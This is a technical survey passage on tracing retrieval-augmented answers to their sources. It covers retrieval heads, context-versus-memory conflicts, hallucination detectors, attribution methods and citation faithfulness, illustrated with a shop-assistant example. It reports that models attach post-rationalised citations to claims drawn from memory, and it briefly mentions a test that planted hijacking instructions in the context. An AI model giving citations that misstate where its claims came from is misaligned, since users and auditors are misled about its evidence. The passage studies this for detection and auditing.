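Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied this definition one token at a time to five models, including Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads qualified at a typical token, but 238 qualified at least once, and the set changed considerably between tokens. The usual fixed list of 20 retrieval heads therefore leaves out much of what happens in a particular answer.

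When the team masked the heads active at each step, Llama's ability to find the needle collapsed. Masking the same number of heads from the fixed list did much less damage. This difference is partly built in, because the method selects heads that already point to the word the model is about to write. The effect of masking more heads is more informative. Other heads, including roughly five to seven from the fixed list, began to copy in place of the masked ones, but accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

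*HeadMem* (2026) compares the effect of masking a fixed set of detected heads with that of masking random ones. Masking 16 detected heads lowered a Llama model's score on a long-context test from 82.5 to 54.4. Masking 64 lowered it to 7.1, while masking random sets of 64 gave a median score of 48.2. In Qwen2.5, masking 16 detected heads lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1, while masking random sets gave a median of 64.2.

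These heads match words in the question to the same words in the text, so they miss evidence that shares no token with the question. Passage B's wording differs from the question's, which may have hurt it in the search. Even if the search had returned B, heads like these would have had little to match, although other parts of the model might have connected it to the question.

### When the passage and the model disagree

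Many experiments give a model text that contradicts what it learned in training and test which of the two it follows. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts that state a falsehood and then begin the same sentence again. If the prompt says that the iPhone was developed by Google, the model can finish the repeated sentence with "Google", copied from the prompt, or "Apple", recalled from training. They traced the outcome to a few attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B.

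Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on both models but found much less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, one head contributed heavily to the copied answer, while several heads shared support for the true answer. When they rephrased the second sentence as a question, the copied answer became markedly weaker, so the original prompts apparently measured, in part, a tendency to finish a repeated sentence. The original data was also supposed to contain only facts that each model knew, but GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, even without the false statement.

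*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the attention heads that favour true answers. Strengthening these heads made the models less likely to repeat true statements from the prompt as well as false ones, which would not be expected if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. The heads' effects also varied by subject area.

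*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that some attention heads contribute to both contextual and parametric knowledge at the same time. An investigator therefore can't tell from a list of active heads whether a claim came from the retrieved text or from training.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran the broadest retest in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, prompts that named a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, although model families differed considerably. They also used the logit lens, which turns the vector after any layer into a prediction as if that layer were the last. In every family, the memorised answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

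The balance between the answers was unstable, however. Changing the wording from a question to a sentence beginning "Of course" changed Qwen3 14B's rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's use of the statement from 29 to 93 percent, but in several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models it lowered use of the statement by as much as 39 points. Training after the initial stage lowered the rate of memorised answers by about 13 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

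All 31 models were more likely to follow the text when the bare false statement was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. RAG supplies text more like these passages, so one-sentence tests may underestimate how much a deployed model follows its sources. Consistent with this, four of the five models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) followed the source 94 to 100 percent of the time when the prompt contained only one.

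### Questions that need both

The right answer often requires both a retrieved passage and knowledge from training. If the search had returned passage B, the assistant would still have needed to know from training that earphones are in-ear items.

*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions that require combining a passage with knowledge from training. In one example, the passage says that Z-man was born on earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The researchers first confirmed that each model could supply the fact missing from the passage. They then counted how often it chose "unknown" on a set of biology questions.

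| Model | No passage | Relevant but incomplete passage | Same passage, told to use its own knowledge | All facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 63% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 40% | 81% | 74% | 29% |

For most of the models, a helpful passage made them less likely to answer, even though they already had the rest of the information they needed. A firmer instruction helped some of them a lot, so the knowledge was still available. Cheng and colleagues examined only outputs, so their results can't show whether the missing fact never became active inside the model or did and was then overridden. Interventions like those on ATLAS could test this, but they need access to the model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for GPT-4o or o1-preview.

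### Detectors that read the internals

If copying and recall leave different traces, a program might compare them and flag answers that make too little use of the retrieved text. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a detector. It looks for hallucinations, here meaning statements that the retrieved text contradicts or doesn't support, in cases where that text is accurate and relevant.

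For each token in the answer, ReDeEP computes two scores. The external context score, E, uses selected copying heads. The program takes the 10 percent of retrieved tokens that a head weights most, averages their final vectors, and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the vector of the answer token. The parametric knowledge score, P, uses selected feed-forward layers late in the network. The program applies the logit lens before and after each layer and measures how much the layer changed the prediction. The token's hallucination score is then

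H = α ΣP − β ΣE

where α and β are positive constants and the sums run over the selected layers and heads. The answer's score is the average over its tokens.

Sun and colleagues supported this with interventions. Disturbing the copying heads or amplifying the selected feed-forward layers reduced the probability of truthful answers much more than doing the same to other components. They also found that when an answer was wrong, the copying heads had usually attended to the right text. More often, the model lost the information later, while generating the answer. A plot of attention weights could therefore show attention to the right passage even when the model didn't use it in the answer.

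On RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked the hallucinations, the better of two versions of ReDeEP reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen one without hallucinations, so guessing would give 0.5.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, traced most of this accuracy to the mix of tasks in the test. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarization and data-to-text writing, in which a model writes prose from structured data. Models hallucinate far more often in data-to-text writing. Llama 2 7B did so in 86 percent of those responses, against 52 percent for question answering and 46 percent for summaries. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and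 nothing else reached an AUC of 0.71. ReDeEP did much worse on single tasks than on the three combined.

| Model | All tasks together | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

ReDeEP's AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, when it was tuned on RAGTruth and tested on another dataset, Dolly. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did about as well as ReDeEP when they were trained and tested on the same dataset, and they also fell to near chance on a new one.

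*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) then tested ReDeEP on TRIVIA+, a benchmark with longer passages. With Llama 2 7B, ReDeEP's F1 score, which reflects both missed hallucinations and false alarms, was 0.54, down from 0.63 on RAGTruth. Across the two models tested, ReDeEP could not process 14 to 22 percent of the responses because the context was too long. A language model that read the passage and the answer and judged whether they agreed scored 0.69 on TRIVIA+. For catching unsupported statements, checking the answer against the passage currently seems to work better than using these internal signals.

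ReDeEP's scores may also not measure what their names suggest. *FACTUM* (2026) objects that the parametric score relies on the logit lens, which it considers an unreliable guide to a model's internal state. *FACTUM* also says the context score covers the whole prompt, but the formula Sun and colleagues published uses only attention to the retrieved text.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) tried to validate the two scores used in *LUMINA* directly. The context score measures how much the next-token prediction changes when random documents replace the retrieved ones. The internal score depends on how late in the network the final prediction forms. As expected, the context score was higher with documents than without, and the internal score was lower. LUMINA's AUC was 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth and above 0.9 on the HalluRAG dataset, where ReDeEP scored 0.68 to 0.79. However, one of the team's own checks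 confirmed that the internal score runs higher on data-to-text responses than on summaries. The RAGTruth figures would be more convincing if the team had broken them down by task, since that difference inflated ReDeEP's results.

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders, with conflicting results. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports AUCs above 0.80 on RAGTruth and Dolly. Dubanowska and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sparse-autoencoder features.

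### From these experiments to the shop's assistant

Most of the interventions described above involved one short fact in open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, whereas a deployed assistant may read several long passages and write several paragraphs. Many also used falsehoods that a real collection would rarely contain. Still, some findings have held up across several models and research teams. Supplied text often outweighs what a model learned in training, and disabling a small share of the attention heads badly damages copying. Claims about what a particular head does, or which source a model generally prefers, have held up much less well.

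If the shop ran an open model, its engineer could directly test whether the "30 days" came from passage A. This would take one extra run, with attention to that phrase blocked, to see whether the model still wrote "30". If the figure disappeared, it had probably depended on the passage. If it remained, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might have relied on parametric knowledge all along or fallen back on it only once the phrase was blocked, much as other heads began copying when Lin and colleagues masked the usual ones. With a commercial model available only over the internet, the engineer couldn't block anything inside it and would have to change the passages and compare the answers.

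## Methods for tracing an answer to the supplied passages

Context attribution measures how much each part of the supplied text influenced an output, usually by changing the prompt and recording the effect. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) define the task as finding which parts of the context, if any, led a model to generate a particular statement. This differs from finding passages that support the statement. Suppose a model misreads the shop's 30-day policy and writes "60 days". No passage supports that claim, but the policy caused it, so context attribution should identify the policy.

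In most of these methods, the software changes the prompt, appends the model's original answer, and reads off the probability that the model now gives each token of that answer, without generating a new one. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. Each altered prompt takes one run of the model. To study a single statement, the software keeps the part of the answer before it and uses only the probabilities of that statement's tokens.

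### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each part of the context in turn and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of part i as

LOO(i) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without i)

where R is the answer, Q the question and C the full context. The parts can be passages, paragraphs or sentences. With n parts, the method needs n + 1 runs, one with everything in place and one for each removal. It needs access to the probability of a chosen answer, but not to the model's weights.

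Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how long they have to return a kettle. The search finds passage D from the returns policy and passage E from the help pages, both of which give a 30-day limit, and passage F about gift wrapping. The model answers "30 days". Removing F does not change the answer's probability, whatever else is in the prompt. The other removals have these effects.

| Passages left in the prompt | Log-probability of the answer | Probability |
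|---|---|---|
| D, E and F | −0.10 | 90% |
| E and F | −0.15 | 86% |
| D and F | −0.15 | 86% |
| F only | −2.50 | 8% |

Leave-one-out gives D and E a score of 0.05 each and F a score of 0. Removing both D and E lowers the probability of "30 days" to 8 percent, but leave-one-out removes only one passage at a time, so the other still states the answer and the scores stay low. An engineer who read those scores would wrongly conclude that the passages hardly mattered and that the model's answer came mostly from its training.

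Retrieval makes this situation likely because a search for passages similar to a question tends to return passages similar to each other, and a well-documented fact will often appear in several of them.

### Sharing the credit between passages

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem by testing each passage alongside every possible selection of the others. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt in a random order. A passage's Shapley value is the average change in the log-probability when it goes in:

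φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the answer's log-probability when the prompt contains only the passages in S. The sum runs over every set S of passages that excludes passage i, and the fraction is the share of passage orderings in which exactly the passages in S come before i.

In the kettle example, half of the orders put D before E, and adding D then raises the log-probability from −2.50 to −0.15, a gain of 2.35. In the other half, E is already there and D adds only 0.05. D's Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 1.20, and E's is the same. These values divide up the credit for the answer, and they add up to 2.40, the whole difference between having both passages and having neither. Removing only D from the actual prompt would still lower the log-probability by just 0.05, which is the effect that leave-one-out predicts.

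Computing exact Shapley values requires a run for every possible subset of the supplied passages or sentences. Three passages require 8 runs, ten require 1,024, and 51 sentences, about the average context in one common benchmark, require more than two quadrillion. Randl and colleagues used this kind of calculation to find that models often ignore the top-ranked passage, but they note that it is feasible only for small numbers of documents. They also acknowledge that one step of their method assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when all of them answer the same query.

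*MaxShapley* (2025) avoids the repeated runs. It scores how well each source supports each key point of the answer, values a group of sources by the best support that any member gives, and then computes exact Shapley values by arithmetic. For m sources, this takes on the order of m log m steps per key point. The method seems well suited to its purpose, which is to share credit fairly among the providers of material for AI search. It's less suited to finding out what a model used, because it doesn't remove sources to see what happens.

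ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the full set of selections with a small random sample. It works as follows.

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Create a random version of the context by keeping each sentence with probability one half, and repeat this 32 to 256 times.
3. For each version, find the probability p that the model gives the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
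4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, adds a penalty for large weights, which drives most of them to zero.
5. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

The penalty makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of random versions needed grows with k log d, so doubling the length of a context adds few versions. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The method requires the same access as leave-one-out.

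Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small models on two question-answering datasets and one summarization dataset. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Another compared the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. With 32 versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out and attention weights. Attention weights did nearly as well with Llama 3 8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini, so they aren't a dependable substitute. The random-deletion test somewhat favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of deletions, but the test that removed the top sentences does not.

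Random sampling also helps with redundancy, since a quarter of the versions will lack both D and E, but it helps less as the number of copies grows. If five passages state the answer and any one of them is enough, Shapley values give each a fifth of the total credit, while an unpenalised linear fit gives each only a sixteenth. Only one random version in 32 leaves out all five, so a sample of 32 versions has more than a one-in-three chance of including no such version. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources hold the same information. They suggest setting aside a few random versions and checking whether the scores predict their results, which an engineer could do for each answer.

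### Cheaper and finer deletion tests

Liu and colleagues kept leave-one-out as the goal and looked for cheaper ways to approximate it. AttriBoT, their system, combines several shortcuts:

- When the software removes a sentence, the model's calculations for everything before it stay the same. Storing and reusing them saves about half the work in theory, and gave a speed-up of about 1.6 times in practice.
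- The software can remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most.
- A smaller model from the same family can read the large model's answer and do the scoring.
- The small model can also narrow the context to a shortlist, which the large model then scores itself.

On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. Even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Together the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, and scoring an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues report that the results stayed closer to true leave-one-out scores than those of earlier methods, including ContextCite.

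AttriBoT therefore shares leave-one-out's weakness and would still give D and E low scores, though it would compute them faster. The paragraph shortcut could make things worse if two paragraphs contained the same fact, since neither would seem important and the software might discard both. In HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, which suggests that paragraphs there rarely repeat their own key facts. A company's help pages may contain more repetition.

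ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, introduced, also removes one sentence at a time but measures the effect differently. Leave-one-out looks only at the tokens that the model wrote. ARC-JSD compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position, before and after the removal, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, P′) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M)

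P and P′ are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The result ranges from 0, when P and P′ are identical, to 1 bit, when they have nothing in common. A sentence's score is the sum of these results over all positions in the answer. For the answer "A mosquito has two wings", the method picked out a sentence about mosquitoes having "a pair of wings", and the largest divergence came at the word "two".

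ARC-JSD needs n + 1 runs and access to the full list of next-token probabilities, which is more than leave-one-out requires. Li and colleagues tested whether the method's top-scoring sentence was the one the datasets' annotators marked as containing the answer. On average, ARC-JSD was about 10.7 percent more accurate than the other methods, and it was up to three times faster. ContextCite with 32 runs needed less compute on long contexts but was less accurate. This result is only indirect evidence about influence, because the annotators marked where the answer was, not what any model had used.

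Li and colleagues propose reporting that "no evidence passage was used" when every sentence scores below a threshold, and they suggest 0.02 bits. They reason that the model must then have answered from memory or that the passages were irrelevant. The kettle example is a counterexample. If the answer were a single token and the alternatives kept their relative probabilities, removing either D or E alone would produce a divergence of about 0.003 bits. The software would report that the model had used no passage, even though D and E had raised the answer's probability from 8 to 90 percent.

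### Scoring a whole citation

Testing passages as a group avoids this mistake. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, start from a model that writes citations to numbered sentences, then compute two scores for each citation. Necessity is how much the statement's log-probability falls when the software removes all the cited text. Sufficiency is how well the log-probability holds up when only the cited text remains:

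necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

where r is the statement and E here stands for all the cited text. Adding them gives the reward, log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E), because the terms for the full context cancel. In the kettle example, possible citations would score as follows.

| Citation | Necessity | Sufficiency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
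| D | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| D and E | 2.40 | 0.00 | 2.40 |
| F | 0.00 | −2.40 | −2.40 |
| D, E and F | 2.40 | 0.00 | 2.40 |

The reward correctly favours citing D and E together, but it gives the same score to a citation that also includes the irrelevant F, so a model could earn a high reward by citing nearly everything. Chuang and colleagues therefore limited most citations to 384 tokens. When they used the reward for training, they also had to pad the shorter citations in the training examples so that the model would not learn that longer citations are better. Without the padding, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

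The software can sample up to ten citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward, which takes two runs per candidate. On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents, this raised the citation score from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model on its own better citations gave 77.9 with no extra runs when answering, and doing both gave 79.1. ContextCite, with a different 8-billion-parameter model, reached 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. Chuang and colleagues attribute the gap to the software's easier task of choosing among citations that a model has already proposed. The scoring method is another likely reason. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported the statement, so a method that correctly identified an influential but unsupportive sentence would have lost points.

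### Using gradients instead of deletions

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes MIRAGE, a two-step method that uses the model's internal calculations to avoid most of the deletions.

The software first compares the next-token probabilities at each position in the answer with all the retrieved text and with none of it. A large difference marks the token as sensitive to the context. In "You have 30 days", the word "30" might be sensitive and "have" probably wouldn't be.

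For each sensitive token, the software then finds what the model would have written there without the passages, perhaps "14". It computes the gradient of the difference between the probabilities of "30" and "14" with respect to every token in the context. A gradient measures how strongly a small change in an input would affect the output. The software keeps the context tokens with the largest gradients and cites the documents that contain them.

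The method runs the model once with the passages and once without, then does a gradient calculation for each sensitive token. It requires access to the model's weights. Qi and colleagues tested it on answers in five languages, using human judgements of whether each document supported the answer. The method agreed with those judgements 83.4 percent of the time with no tuning and 86.7 percent after calibration on 142 labelled examples. A separate checking model with 11 billion parameters, used with machine translation, reached 84.2 percent. The test covered only the 1,144 of 4,720 examples for which the original model reproduced the recorded answer.

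Qi and colleagues argue that methods based on a model's internals are inherently more faithful than an outside checker because they draw on the calculation that produced the answer. Agreement with human judgements of support can't establish this. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, so if the model is already almost certain of "30", the gradient may be small even though removing the passages would change the answer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that testing every combination of deletions would be the most faithful approach, but they consider it unfeasible for long contexts.

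The table summarises what the methods based on probabilities and gradients require for a context with n parts.

| Method | Output | Model runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | A score per part | n + 1 | Probability of a chosen answer |
| Exact Shapley values | A score per part | 2ⁿ | Probability of a chosen answer |
| ContextCite | A score per part, mostly zeros | 32 to 256 | Probability of a chosen answer |
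| AttriBoT | Approximate leave-one-out scores | Up to about n + 1, many on a smaller model | The model's stored calculations and a smaller relative |
| SelfCite | A chosen citation per statement | 2 per candidate, or none after training | Probability of a chosen answer, plus weights for training |
| ARC-JSD | A score per sentence | n + 1 | All next-token probabilities |
| MIRAGE | Links from answer tokens to documents | 2, plus a gradient per sensitive token | Weights |

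### Generating the answer again

Many companies use models that give them none of this access. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) uses only what a model returns to an ordinary customer. The method changes one passage, reruns the question, and compares the two responses. Each time, the model has to report its answer, its confidence from 0 to 1, and the passages it relied on.

One way to test whether an answer depends on a supplied passage is to remove the passage, replace it with a related one that doesn't support the answer, or add a second copy of it. The tests then measure whether the answer is still correct, whether the passages the model lists come from the right articles, and how far its confidence is from being justified. A score called trace divergence combines changes in the listed passages, the answer and the confidence, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The tests used two similar benchmarks,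 HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, with 100 or 200 questions in each set-up.

| Change to one passage | Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | Qwen3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 54% | 69% |
| Removed | 28.5% | 39% | 48% |
| Replaced | 27% | 37% | 49% |
| Duplicated | 58.5% | 51% | 67% |

In a separate run without passages, Qwen3 answered only 22 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so retrieval was supplying much of the information it needed. A single passage often mattered a great deal.

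Jain and Vedam emphasise effects that measuring correctness alone would miss. In one case, adding a second copy of a passage left a correct answer unchanged but cut the model's stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. On average, duplication produced a trace divergence of about 0.07. They report this as statistically significant, but divergence can't be negative, so even occasional changes will make the average positive. Removing a passage produced a much larger divergence, about 0.63 for Qwen3 on HotpotQA, partly because they preferred to remove passages that the model had listed, which it then couldn't list again.

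Their most useful experiment for the redundancy problem used 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. Removing one passage lowered the answer score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. For seven questions (13.7 percent), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer wrong. These passages look more like substitutes, as with D and E, where either passage is enough, though Jain and Vedam describe them as complementary. The pattern wasn't typical. Across all 51 questions, removing both passages lowered the score by an average of only 0.046 more than the more harmful single removal.

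Asking again can also test a passage that the search didn't return. The shop's engineer suspects that passage B, which contains the hygiene exception, should have been in the prompt for the earphones question. Deletion methods can't score B because they score only the text that the search returned. The engineer can instead add B to the prompt, ask again, and see whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

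### Objections and replies

Deleting text can leave a prompt that no one would have written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John, which adds a falsehood as well as removing a fact. Removing whole passages reduces this problem but gives coarser results. Replacing a passage also keeps the prompt close to its original length. In the CUE-R experiments, replacement did about as much damage as removal, and Qwen3's accuracy was identical whether the substitute was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage. The loss of evidence therefore probably mattered more than the oddness of the prompt. Jain and Vedam still describe their results as sensitivity to changes in the prompt, not as causal contribution in the strongest sense.

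Longer answers pose a related difficulty. Suppose the assistant writes, "The limit is 30 days. You have nine days left." When the software scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, so the model can still calculate "nine" without the returns policy. The policy therefore gets a low score for a sentence that depends on it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Scoring both sentences together would recover the link but wouldn't show which sentence the policy had affected.

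Limited access to a model is harder to work around. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) note in *Cited but Unused* that closed frontier models don't expose the probabilities needed to compare an answer with and without its context. CUE-R shows that researchers can still test such models, but only by looking for visible changes. Detecting a drop from 90 to 86 percent, like the one from removing D, would take hundreds of repeated answers. A smaller open model could score the answer instead, as in AttriBoT, but Liu and colleagues used models from the same family as the one that wrote the answer, so their high correlations don't show that an open model can stand in for another company's closed model.

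The computation required also grows quickly with context length, because a longer context means more deletions and more text to process in each run. Contexts in MuSiQue, another benchmark that combines facts from several articles, average 94 sentences, so leave-one-out needs about 95 runs for one answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. They add that the runs can be done in parallel, that one set of runs covers every statement in the answer, and that a user can request attribution only when it matters. These are good reasons to accept the extra computation for occasional audits, and AttriBoT's savings could make routine use practical for operators who run their own models and can accept approximate scores.

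The main difficulty is that a passage's influence on an answer may not match how well it supports that answer. A passage that states the answer can score near zero if the model could have answered without it, while a passage the model misread can score highly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the second kind of mismatch to detect likely errors, since a statement is more likely to be wrong if the most influential sentences don't support it. Llama 3 8B judged the correctness of its own answers more accurately when they gave it only those sentences than when they gave it the whole context. In another test, they planted instructions in the context to hijack the answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

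The first case has no comparable solution. A model can fall back on parametric knowledge when a passage is removed, just as it can when researchers block its attention to a phrase. If the model had already known the shop's 30-day limit, even the Shapley values of D and E would have been small. Abbas and colleagues found that deletion-based scores only weakly distinguish claims based on the passages from claims based on memory.

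## Whether citations show where an answer came from

Many assistants cite sources for their answers. If the shop's assistant tells a customer that the kettle can be returned within 30 days and cites passage D, the customer can open the returns policy and find the limit there. The citation is then correct, meaning the passage supports the claim. But the model may not have taken the figure from D. It might have learned the limit during training, written "30 days" without using D, and then attached a passage that seemed to fit.

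Wallat, Heuss and colleagues formally defined this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). A citation is faithful if the system retrieved the passage and the passage both supports the statement and causally influenced it. If the passage supports the statement but the model didn't use it to produce the statement, the citation is post-rationalised.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources that support it. Those sources can't have influenced the answer, so Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. When a model writes citations as part of its answer, they could be faithful, but it takes an experiment to find out.

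### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved text. They gave it five Wikipedia passages for each question in Natural Questions, a set of real user queries. From each answer they took a short cited statement, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin". They appended it to a passage that the model had not cited for that statement, then asked the question again. The added words were not evidence for anything, so a model that cites passages for their content should have ignored them.

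Among answers that repeated the statement, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is probably common, but call their evidence limited.

The 55 percent figure is hard to interpret without a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and compared it with control runs in which they planted no words. In every control run, the model again cited a passage it had already cited for another sentence, because the researchers had selected that passage for being cited. Planting words lowered the citation rate to between 79 and 90 percent.

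Passages the model had left uncited avoid this problem because their citation rate without planting is zero. With planted words, Qwen cited these passages for 14.0 percent of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8 percent on HAGRID, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia and RAGTruth on other web text, so a rate from one collection may not hold for another. Khan and Bhuyan also counted more strictly than Wallat and colleagues, but counting a citation anywhere in the answer raised the Natural Questions figure only to 17.8 percent. Most of the gap from 57 percent must have other causes, such as the different model and prompt.

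In one case, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

This shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It doesn't show that the name came from memory, because Qwen might have taken it from the article both times and given the wrong citation number the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the altered one, since that passage did contain the claim's words.

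They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards mainly for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, did slightly worse on RAGTruth. This is expected if the reward never depends on the citations. However, the test could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points, and the agents worked from fixed passages instead of searching.

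### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues tested the origin of the claim itself, using a method they call counterfactual value substitution.

1. Find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in those passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, label the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original value, label the claim as coming from memory.

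They discarded cases where the new answer contained neither value and cases where the question itself contained the original value. In the kettle example, the engineer would change "30 days" to "35 days" in passages D and E. An answer of 35 would show that the model relied on the passages.

Qwen2.5 7B gave both unfaithful and faithful citations. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, with a date in the passages changed to 1866, it answered 1037 and cited two of the passages anyway. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, it followed the altered text and answered June 29, 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

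The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, a question-answering dataset, with five passages each.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% (12 of 27) | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% (36 of 38) | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% (35 of 35) | 96% |
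| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% (50 of 56) | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% (66 of 70) | 98% |

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of where a claim came from. In this test, the claims from memory contradicted the passages cited for them. If the passages had not been altered, the same answers would have agreed with them, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the claims came from memory.

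An early version of the test gave much higher rates because it changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might say 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 could have read the year in the title, but the test counted that answer as coming from memory. The team found the error when human annotators disagreed with 18 of the automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. Fixing it lowered the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent and for Llama from 22.3 to 15.7 percent. On QAMPARI, Qwen's rate fell from 16.2 to 2.4 percent. Other experiments that swap facts in passages could easily contain the same error.

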